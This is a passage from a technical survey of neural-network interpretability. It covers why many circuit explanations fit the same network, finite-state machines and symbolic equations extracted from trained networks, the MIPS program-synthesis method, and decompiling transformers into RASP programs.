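Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one by the second. Networks that had to compute several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained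 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they assign the same algorithm to different neurons, so the 45,543 explanations contain far fewer distinct algorithms. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise that the researchers added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Most of the explanations are probably only how-possibly explanations. But they passed the same tests that researchers use on larger networks, where nobody can list the alternatives.

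*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes two causes of this surplus. One is underspecification, where the observations are too few or too weak to tell explanations apart. The other is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. In that case, two different circuits may both pass because the network contains both, and a complete explanation would have to include both.

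### Matching any network to any algorithm

So far, each gate's value has corresponded to particular neurons. In larger networks, a property is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first convert a layer's activations into new variables, using a function called an alignment map, and look for the algorithm's values among those. The map must be reversible so that researchers can change one of the new variables and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers use linear maps, in which every new variable is a weighted sum of activations.

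In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the map between network and algorithm be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it, and passes every test that swaps values between inputs.

The proof depends mainly on input-injectivity, the assumption that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Suppose an algorithm computes an intermediate value v. Since every input produces its own pattern of activations, a researcher can define a map that sends each pattern to the v that the algorithm would compute for that input. Another variable keeps the rest of the information. If the researcher then overwrites v, the map only has to send the altered variables back to some activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and a further assumption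 guarantees that every layer has such activations. Because the map works like a lookup table, the match would succeed even if nothing in the network computed v.

A layer that discards information breaks the assumption. In the hand-built network for the maximum of two numbers, the pairs (3, 5) and (4, 5) both produce the activations 0, 5 and 0, so no map can recover the first number from them. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all the information about their input, if one ignores rounding.

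A theorem about arbitrary maps might not matter in practice if nobody could find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks to act as maps for Pythia, a family of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave the keys to". The algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, it passed 100 per cent of the tests on models with random weights, which could not do the task. In another experiment, the team matched an algorithm to a small untrained network with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

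### Choosing among explanations that pass

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's score rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's ability, while the most complex nonlinear map scored close to 100 per cent from the start. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this in favour of linear maps, but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Evidence also suggests that networks store some properties nonlinearly, which a linear map could miss.

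Preferring shorter explanations does not reliably single one out. When Méloux and colleagues kept only the simplest explanations, many remained, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a model with two minimal explanations that are mirror images of each other, so neither is simpler. It is also unclear how much more accurate a complicated map must be to justify its complexity.

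Testing explanations on new inputs is more effective at catching maps that have memorised their examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested a nonlinear map on sentences with names that had not appeared in its training, it did badly. But the maps had passed on new sentences with familiar names, so the result depends on how different the new inputs are. XOR has no new inputs to try, so only new interventions could separate the explanations. It is also useful to apply the same method to a network with random weights. If an explanation scores equally well there, its score is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

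One can also accept that several explanations are equally good. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in terms of either positions and velocities (Lagrangian) or positions and momenta (Hamiltonian) with identical predictions. For some purposes, having several explanations does no harm. Wu and colleagues' guarantees of accuracy, for example, would remain valid if someone found another explanation of the same networks. But it matters to an engineer who wants to change one part of a network, because two explanations may differ on what that part does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one.

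That requires a way of deciding when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat them as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering components that its behaviour does not depend on. They check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if they do half the time. Networks that score 1 count as using the same method.

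Sun and Toneva tested this against known answers by writing six algorithms by hand as transformers. Each algorithm decides whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four are based on sorting and two on counting, and they made 100 variants of each. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other but only 0.01 with the counting ones.

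They then compared Pythia models with GPT-2, an older family of language models, on completing sentences with the right name. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The similarity scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such scores are reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. However, the method does not identify the shared algorithm, and researchers must first find out which components matter. It also measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it could miss similarities that only a nonlinear map would reveal.

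## Finite-state machines and equations fitted to networks

Nanda and colleagues found the Fourier formula by examining a network's weights and activations. A computer can instead do much of this work by searching a class of simple machines, such as finite-state machines or short equations, for one that fits the network's outputs or hidden activations. But a machine can fit well and still reach its answers by different steps than the network does.

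### States and transitions

Suppose a machine reads 0s and 1s and has to put out 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is odd. This task is called parity, and two states are enough for it:

| State | Output | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | odd |
| odd | 1 | odd | even |

The machine starts in the even state. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 it moves to odd, stays there, returns to even and ends in odd. It works for sequences of any length because it only has to store its current state.

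Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden neurons on parity, using every sequence of up to ten symbols. The network also answered correctly for sequences of 10,000 symbols. To find out why, they recorded the hidden state after each sequence. If two sequences produce the same 100 activations, the network responds identically to any symbols that follow, so the two count as one state. Once every transition leads to a state already found, the states and transitions form a finite-state machine.

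They extracted a machine in this way after every pass through the training data. Early on, the machine grew into a tree with a separate state for each sequence, which amounts to memorising the examples. When the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. The machine became finite, and the network suddenly solved sequences of every length. This happened only with enough training data and small enough initial weights.

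The final machine had far more than two states until a standard algorithm, which merges states with identical future outputs, reduced it to the two-state machine in the table. The larger machine follows the network more closely, because the network keeps separate hidden states that the algorithm merges. The two-state machine is easier to read and gives the same answers, but it hides this redundancy.

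### Dividing up the hidden states

In most trained networks, hidden states that play the same role are close together but not identical, so building a finite-state machine from them requires deciding which ones to group. In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) divided each neuron's activation range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With two neurons and q = 3, this gives a grid of nine cells. Their program starts in the cell that contains the initial hidden state, feeds the network a 0 or a 1 from that state, and records which cell each input leads to. It repeats this from each new cell until it finds no more. If several hidden states fall in one cell, the program follows only the first it reached.

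In their example, the network had learned to reject any sequence with three 0s in a row. The program visited only some of the nine cells, and the resulting machine was correct. The smallest machine for this task has four states. Three record whether the sequence so far ends in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth is for sequences that have already had three 0s in a row.

Different values of q can give different machines. Omlin and Giles extracted three from a single network, with q = 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified the training sequences correctly. They recommended choosing the smallest machine that does so, and tested this advice on 25 networks that had learned from 1,000 examples a language defined by a random ten-state machine. The networks misclassified 4.59 per cent of random 1,000-symbol sequences, the smallest machines 0.02 per cent and the other machines 4.41 per cent.

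Omlin and Giles wanted to recover the rule behind the training data, and the smallest machine did this very well. It works less well as a substitute for the network, because the two must disagree on more than 4.5 per cent of the long sequences. The networks made errors on those sequences because their hidden states became less stable as the sequences grew longer, which can't happen in a machine with fixed states.

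Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, objected that dividing up a continuous space can produce states that don't exist. Two hidden states belong together only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, and being close is no guarantee of that. One of Kolen's examples is a system that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at every step and drops the whole part. It outputs A, B or C depending on which third of the range the number is in. Starting from 0.10 and 0.11, it develops as follows:

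| Step | From 0.10 | Output | From 0.11 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | A | 0.11 | A |
| 1 | 0.20 | A | 0.22 | A |
| 2 | 0.40 | B | 0.44 | B |
| 3 | 0.80 | C | 0.88 | C |
| 4 | 0.60 | B | 0.76 | C |

Dividing the space of hidden states into smaller cells only delays the point at which states from the same cell give different outputs. Kolen showed this in a recurrent network with three neurons. A thousand hidden states started within 0.01 of a common centre, and after 17 steps some gave one output and some the other. Kolen concluded that the kind of machine extracted can depend on how the researcher divides the space rather than on the network. This objection does not apply where hidden states coincide, as van Rossem and Saxe found for parity. It also does not matter to an engineer who wants only the machine and discards the network.

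Some networks have no equivalent finite-state machine. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned languages that no finite-state machine can process.

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested the grouping of hidden states on small transformers, in a setting where the right machine was known. A random process with four hidden states produced the training sequences, and the transformers learned to predict the next symbol almost as well as possible. X then sorted their activations into four clusters, counted how often one cluster followed another, and compared the result with the true transition probabilities. The table gives the distance between the two (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match):

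| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Clusters shuffled at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| partly | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easiest case, an untrained network yields almost the same machine as the trained one, so the machine is less convincing than it looks. The symbols reveal so much about the state that even random weights preserve this information. Training improved the match noticeably only in the middle case. X also replaced activations with others from the same cluster or from a different one. In the easiest case, replacements from a different cluster changed the predictions far more than those from the same cluster, so the clusters do affect the output. In the hardest case, there was almost no difference.

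### Questioning the network

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoid choosing a grid in advance. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite-state machine by asking questions, and let the trained network answer them:

1. L* asks the network to classify some short sequences and proposes the smallest machine that fits the answers.
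2. A second program divides the network's hidden states into cells, very coarsely at first, and compares the machine this gives with the proposed one.
3. If the two machines disagree on a sequence, the network classifies it. If the proposed machine was wrong, L* uses the sequence to refine it. If the division was wrong, the program splits a cell.
4. The process repeats until the two machines agree or time runs out.

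For a parity network, the first machine L* builds might have a single state and always output "even". The sequence 1 is a counterexample, so L* adds a state for "odd". The final machine may still differ from the network on sequences that nobody tried.

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on the Tomita grammars, seven simple languages of 0s and 1s, and recovered each one in under two seconds. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later also obtained faithful machines for all seven by merging states. Weiss and colleagues then tested their method on networks trained on random ten-state machines. Most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155, and they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of sequences. Omlin and Giles's grid did badly on the same networks. Even with two intervals per neuron, 50 neurons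 give 2⁵⁰ cells. After 1,000 seconds the grid's machines were still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states.

The query method can be informative even when it fails. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise balanced brackets, which requires unlimited memory if nesting is unlimited. Each successive machine handled one more level of nesting, up to eight. One of the last disagreements between machine and network was over an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although it had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly.

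Another network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, correctly classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After 178 seconds, L* produced a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training data, and the next refinement did not finish within the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine describes what this network learned.

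A machine from this method includes the network's mistakes where the search finds them, so it is a better guide to the network's behaviour than Omlin and Giles's smallest machine. It is weaker evidence about how the network works internally, because the program uses hidden states only to find useful questions, and L* builds the machine from the network's answers. Two networks that always gave the same answers would produce the same finished machine, even if their neurons behaved differently.

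### Formulas for forces and dark matter

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of numbers. A typical program starts with random formulas made of variables, constants and operations such as + and ÷. It keeps the better ones, changes or combines them, and repeats. Longer formulas can always fit at least as well as shorter ones, so the program reports the best formula it found at each length, and someone has to choose among them.

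Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the formula with the largest drop in the logarithm of the error per unit of added length. Suppose a search for a force that depends on the distance r gives these candidates, with a and b as fitted constants:

| Formula | Length | Error | Drop in log error per unit of length |
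|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.40 | – |
| a/r | 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| a/r² | 5 | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| a/r² + b·r | 9 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

The rule selects a/r². The last formula fits slightly better but pays for it with four more symbols.

The simplest way to use such formulas on a network is to fit one to its inputs and outputs. *Global and Local Interpretation of black-box Machine Learning models* (2021) calls the result a "model of a model". *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) describes Alaa and van der Schaar's symbolic metamodels, which use a family of functions that includes most familiar ones, such as exponentials and cosines. These functions have adjustable constants, so gradient descent can fit them. A metamodel imitates the network's outputs but has no parts to compare with the network's hidden layers.

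Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to parts of a network. They trained graph networks, which represent particles as points with connections between them, to predict how simulated particles accelerate. One learned function computes a message, a list of numbers, for each pair of particles. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and another learned function turns the sum into an acceleration. In Newton's mechanics, a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass, so the messages might be forces.

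How closely the messages matched the true forces depended on how many numbers each message contained. With 100 numbers per message, the strongest ones were almost unrelated to the true forces (R² of at most 0.036). With only as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions, R² was at least 0.947. A penalty that pushed unneeded numbers towards zero worked about as well for gravity-like forces and springs, but not for charged particles.

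For springs in two dimensions, symbolic regression found this formula for one of the numbers in a message:

0.60Δx + 1.36Δy − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

Here Δx and Δy are the distances along the two axes. Apart from rounding and the tiny constant, this equals (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r). A spring with a natural length of 1 pulls with a strength proportional to r − 1, so the components of its force are proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and Δy(1 − 1/r). The number is therefore a weighted sum of the two force components. The network's numbers need not follow the simulation's axes, because the next function can rotate the forces back.

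This is better evidence of mechanism than a fit to the outputs, because the formula describes an intermediate quantity that the network passes on. But Cranmer and colleagues designed and trained the network to make such a quantity likely. The networks with 100-number messages learned the same task, but nobody could read forces off their messages in this way.

They then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and the task was to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is. The data came from a simulation with 215,854 halos. The messages seemed to contain only one informative number, and symbolic regression produced this account:

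e = sum over neighbouring halos of (C₄ + neighbour's mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ · distance)^C₇)

excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃ · halo's own mass)

The C's are constants. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

In a further test, Cranmer and colleagues left the densest 20 per cent of halos out of the training data:

| | Error on training halos | Error on the densest halos |
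|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula stayed accurate on unfamiliar halos, while the network's error more than doubled. This makes the formula more useful to a cosmologist but a less faithful substitute for the network. Part of the gap may come from the method's last step, in which the researchers refitted the constants to the simulation data rather than to the network.

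### Equations for classifiers

A network that predicts an acceleration has to output the right number, but a classifier only has to put each input in the right group. Wetzel (2024) argues in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* that this freedom generally makes it impossible to write a classifier as an equation, even when the classifier relies on a quantity that has a short equation.

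Suppose a network has to decide whether a point lies outside an ellipse, where g = x₁² + 2x₂² is greater than 1. The network could compute g, g³ + g, or any other function that increases with g, and set its threshold to match. Training usually produces an irregular function with no short formula. An equation fitted to the network's output would have to reproduce these irregularities too.

Wetzel treats all these functions as equivalent and looks for the simplest one. Two functions f and g are equivalent if each can be calculated from the other, so that f = φ(g) for some reversible φ. Wetzel tests this without knowing φ by comparing gradients, which list how fast a function changes as each input increases. By the chain rule, the gradient of f at each point is the gradient of g multiplied by a single number, so both lie along the same line.

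At the point (1, 1), for example, the gradient of g is (2, 4). The gradient of g³ + g is (56, 112), which is 28 times as long. Scaled to length 1, both become (0.447, 0.894). Wetzel's program computes these scaled gradients for the trained network at many points and searches for a short formula whose scaled gradients match.

Wetzel tried this on networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, trained on six classification rules, and reports four exact forms and two good approximations. A direct search for a formula that separates the data, without a network, found three of the six. For one of the two approximations, the true rule was that x₁x₂ divided by a quantity D must exceed 1, and the search on the network returned x₁x₂ − D. Both formulas put the boundary where x₁x₂ equals D, so the network may have learned the difference rather than the ratio. Wetzel instead suspects an approximation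 error in the search.

Wetzel concludes from a seventh experiment that "replication is not interpretation". In one group of points, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1, and in the other both were below 1. The direct search used x₁x₂ alone, which separates the groups perfectly. The network's gradients matched x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, which is above 2 in the first group and below 2 in the second. The two rules would put a new point with x₁x₂ = 0.5 and x₃x₄ = 5 in different groups.

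Wetzel describes the method as functional rather than mechanistic. It identifies the quantity that a neuron's output depends on, but not how the 2,000 hidden neurons compute it. Applying the method to a hidden neuron as well would reveal some of the intermediate steps.

### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, combined state machines with symbolic regression in a fully automatic method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). MIPS first looks for a very small recurrent network that does a task without errors. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to make the weights as simple as possible without changing the network's answers.

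Next, MIPS checks whether the hidden states form a regular pattern. If a neuron's activations are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the activations are 1.5 times the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. The program can use the integers instead. If the hidden states form four clusters, MIPS treats them as two bits, tries every way of labelling the clusters, and keeps the labels that give the shortest program. Each update of the network is now a table of integers or bits, and MIPS uses symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduces it.

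For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters. One bit was the current digit of the answer and the other was the carry. With clearer variable names, the program works like this:

```
carry = 0
for a, b in zip(first, second):
    digit = a ^ b ^ carry
    carry = (a + b + carry) > 1
    output.append(digit)
```

The symbol ^ means XOR, so the digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1. This is how people add by hand, starting from the last digit.

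Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that recurrent networks could learn perfectly, and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model in January 2024. The language model saw example inputs and outputs and had three attempts to write a correct program:

| | GPT-4 Turbo succeeded | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS succeeded | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

MIPS solved 32 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 30. Only MIPS solved parity and 12 other tasks. GPT-4 Turbo solved the task of finding the largest number so far, but MIPS did not.

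The near tie is out of date, because language models have since become far better at programming and often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Michaud and colleagues warned that the benchmark could never show that MIPS outperforms language models, which could already write much more complicated programs. MIPS also takes its variables from the network's hidden state, whereas a language model that sees only examples writes a new program that may have nothing in common with the network's method.

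MIPS comes closest of these methods to a mechanistic explanation because its programs update the same information as the network, in the same order, and researchers can check each variable against the activations at every step. The programs don't explain how the neurons compute each update, because MIPS fits its update formulas to a table of results.

MIPS also needs a network whose stored values convert cleanly into integers, which is unusual. It sometimes failed because noise put a few wrong integers in the table, so no short formula fitted it. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored continuous quantities that MIPS could not turn into integers. Michaud and colleagues applied MIPS only to recurrent networks. Researchers who derive programs from transformer weights use other methods.

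One advantage of a program over a network is that existing tools can check the program. Michaud and colleagues used a tool called Dafny to prove that the addition program is correct for any two binary numbers. To extend the proof to the network, someone would also have to prove that the network's hidden states stay close to the four clusters however long the numbers are.

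## Translating between transformers and programs

MIPS derives a program from a recurrent network by fitting formulas to a table of the network's updates. Researchers can translate a transformer into a program more directly, because one programming language has operations that correspond to a transformer's parts. They can translate the weights into that language piece by piece and then simplify the result.

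### RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who had earlier extracted finite-state machines from networks by querying them, introduced the language RASP (restricted access sequence processing) in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Most variables in RASP are sequences with one value for each position of the input, just as the residual stream holds one list of numbers for each position. An elementwise operation works on each position separately, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions with two operations that together correspond to an attention head. `select` marks which positions each position reads from, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the third position selects the first two, it receives 15.

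Two lines are enough to reverse a string:

```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "cat", with positions numbered from 0, position 0 selects position 2 and receives "t", position 1 selects itself, and position 2 receives "c". *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) points out that a RASP program also determines how many layers and heads a transformer needs to run it.

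Finding the most frequent character in a string takes three lines:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The program comes from *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) and is written in that paper's dialect, D-RASP. In D-RASP, `select` produces scores that softmax turns into weights, as in a real transformer. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for every other token. The first line has no selector, so it averages these lists with equal weight on every position. With a start marker and a separator, "banana" takes up eight positions, so the average is 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 each for "b" and the two markers. The second line uses each letter's average as its logit and ignores the markers, so "a" gets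 the highest logit.

*Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so researchers can test their methods on networks whose mechanism is known. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) instead restricts training so that the finished transformer converts directly into readable code, which programmers can debug with ordinary tools. These restrictions make training harder. The networks perform worse on longer inputs, and some of the programs are still complicated and unintuitive.

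Neither approach explains a transformer trained in the usual way. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gave short RASP programs for counting, copying and finding the most frequent token, and conjectured that if a task has a short program of this kind, transformers that learn it on short inputs will also handle longer ones. But a transformer might generalise without running that program. To check, Huang and colleagues built a decompiler, which turns trained weights into a program.

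### An exact translation

The decompiler starts with layer normalisation, the rescaling step that earlier sections left out. Before each attention layer and MLP, a transformer subtracts the mean from the list of numbers at a position and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. It then scales and shifts the numbers by learned constants. The lists (1, 3, 5) and (2, 6, 10) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before the learned constants apply. The decompiler replaces the standard deviation with a fixed number. If that number is 1.63, the first list still becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22), but the second becomes (−2.45, 0, 2.45). The replacement is harmless only if the spread of the numbers stays about the same, or if later layers don't depend on the spread.

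This step matters because the standard deviation depends on everything in the stream. With a fixed divisor, normalising the sum of two contributions gives the same result as normalising each one and then adding them, so the decompiler can follow each contribution separately.

It then gives each path through the network its own variable. At the start, the residual stream is the sum of a code for the token and a code for its position. An attention head multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, and since both contain these two codes, the product expands like (a + b)(c + d) into four terms:

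- The token at the current position and the token at the other position.
- The current token and the other position's number.
- The current position's number and the other token.
- The two position numbers.

Each term becomes a `select` line with its own table. The table for the first term has a row and a column for every token, so a reader can look up how strongly "a" attends to "b". The head's output becomes two `aggregate` lines, one that averages tokens and one that averages positions. The MLP adds an elementwise operation, and each of the five variables has a `project` line for its effect on the logits. With the final softmax, a transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines.

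Huang and colleagues prove that this translation is exact if the simplified layer normalisation is exact. The program then gives the same outputs as the transformer for every input up to the transformer's maximum length, and one can compute the program directly from the weights. At every layer, the residual stream is also a weighted sum of the program's variables, so the translation preserves the intermediate steps as well as the outputs. The proof goes through the layers in order and expands the sums as in the example.

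The assumption is never exactly true of a trained model, so researchers have to measure how much difference the simplification makes. The theorem's translation also copies the MLPs into the program unchanged, so it does not explain them. It does supply the variable names that Olah found missing from a network's parameters, since most of the program's tables have rows and columns that stand for tokens or positions.

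### Sixteen million lines

The exact program grows exponentially with the number of layers. One of the models that learned to find the most frequent character had four layers with four heads each. In every layer, each variable gains four averaged copies, one for each head. The decompiler also tries to split each MLP into separate functions with one input each, which doubles the number of variables. The theorem does not cover this approximation. The number of variables grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. In the last layer, each of the four heads compares every pair of 2,000 variables, which takes 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

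Most of these lines make no difference to the answer, and the decompiler finds them by cutting connections between components. To cut a connection, it replaces what passes through it with a constant. Trying every combination of cuts would take too long, so each connection has an adjustable gate, and gradient descent trains all the gates together. The loss penalises both the outputs' distance from the original model's and the number of connections that remain. The same training also adjusts the constants and the fixed divisors for layer normalisation.

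The decompiler avoids writing out all 16 million lines by first cutting connections between whole heads and MLPs, since each connection stands for many lines. It then expands the remaining connections into single paths and prunes those, and finally does the same for the products of queries and keys. For this model, three lines remained, and they do the same thing as the program for "banana". A model with one layer and four heads, whose full translation had 56 lines, reduced to the same program. The number of lines does not depend on the width of the residual stream, so a model with 256 numbers at each position and a related one with 16 also gave matching programs.

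In the last step, the decompiler tries to replace the remaining tables and functions with primitives, simple operations from a fixed library. The library includes tables that select the same token, the previous position, or every third position. For the MLPs, it includes a function that leaves its input unchanged and one that turns the largest share into 1 and the others into 0. The decompiler accepts a replacement only if the program still agrees closely with the model. It simplifies the tables it doesn't replace by pushing their entries towards zero and whole numbers.

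Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90 per cent. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree at every position where the model has to give an answer. If the model copies a string of 100 tokens, a single difference makes the whole input a mismatch.

However, the programs are only partly explicit. In the programs Huang and colleagues published, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLP functions. A person has to interpret the rest from tables of numbers or sample inputs and outputs.

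### Copying a string

One of the clearest programs comes from a model with two layers that copies a list of different numbers. Apart from some settings for the markers, it looks like this:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
logits2 = project(op=(out==end))
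prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the input is a start marker, the numbers 7, 3 and 9, and a separator. The first two lines store the previous token at every position. The variable `a1` therefore holds the start marker at the 7, 7 at the 3, 3 at the 9, and 9 at the separator. The next two lines find the position where `a1` equals the current token and retrieve the token there:

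| Current token | Position found | Token retrieved | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | the 7, which follows the start marker | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | the 3, which follows 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | the 9, which follows 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | the separator, which follows 9 | separator | end marker |

A special setting for the separator produces the first row. In the last row, the program finds no number to copy, so the small constant in `logits2` that favours the end marker determines the output. The program agrees with the model on 94 per cent of inputs.

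Elhage and colleagues found the same mechanism in pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. A circuit for this task would connect the output to every earlier position, since the matching token could be anywhere, and it would apply to only one input length. One `select` line in the program covers all these connections and works for any length up to the model's maximum.

We can also see from the program that it would fail on a list such as 7, 3, 7, 9, where 7 is followed by both 3 and 9, because `a2` would be an average of the two. Another model handled lists in which numbers may repeat but pairs may not, so it had to match two tokens at once. Huang and colleagues decompiled this model at two points in its training and found that its method had changed, even though it was almost perfect on all lengths at both points. The earlier program made two separate comparisons and added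 their scores, while in the later one an MLP first combined three tokens into a single variable.

Some programs use tricks that a programmer might not think of. One model had learned a language of nested brackets, with "a" for opening, "b" for closing and at most four brackets open at once. Averaging gives the model only each symbol's share of the string, not its count, but the start marker always appears exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit. After "aab", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for "a" and 1/4 for "b". The share of "a" exceeds the share of "b" by 1/4, which is one unit, so one bracket is open. The program allows another "a" as long as the difference is less than four units, and allows the string to end when the difference is zero.

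### Models that generalise and models that don't

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and then tested them on 51 to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and counting, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each task, they chose the model that did best on the longer inputs:

| | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled among these | Did not generalise | Decompiled among these |
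|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

No model generalised on three of the algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. Within tasks, too, the decompiler tended to work on the models that generalised. For example, it worked on two models that had learned to copy lists backwards and got more than 99 per cent of the longest inputs right. A third model of similar size was perfect on short inputs but got none of the longest ones right, and it could not be decompiled.

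The pattern was weaker when Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks from different random starting weights. On a task that interleaves three strings, the decompiler succeeded with two models that had not generalised, and on copying lists with unique pairs, it failed with three that had generalised. All ten models that learned to find the most frequent character gave the same program, even though their pruned networks were wired in seven different ways.

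Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the models themselves. They argue that a model that breaks down on longer inputs probably relies on a collection of heuristics, so it has no short program to extract. The evidence partly supports them. When they left layer normalisation unchanged, most of the models that resisted decompilation still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and required the program to match each model only on the short inputs. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, simplifying layer normalisation still reduced match accuracy to almost zero, so even their correct answers came from something complicated.

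Those three models have fairly simple programs for the short inputs on which they work. They still fail the stricter test, which is a problem with the test, because a program must also reproduce their erratic answers on long inputs. A short program for the training range would be useful to know, but it can't explain why a model fails outside that range.

Other failures look more like limits of the decompilation method. Decompilation failed for five languages on which the models generalised, in every case because the model depended on ordinary layer normalisation. One was the bracket language with at most three open brackets. The decompiler succeeded with limits of two, four and twelve, and changing the threshold in the program for four would give a program for three, so the task clearly has a short program. The model for three either used a different algorithm or combined the same one with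 a division that D-RASP can't express.

D-RASP itself may be too weak to express another of the five languages, which contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. According to theory, a close relative of D-RASP can't represent this language, though the model was perfect on every length tested. How short a program can be also depends on the programming language. A finite-state machine needs only two states to compute parity, but the transformer that did best on parity was right on only 63 per cent of the longest inputs, where guessing would give about 50.

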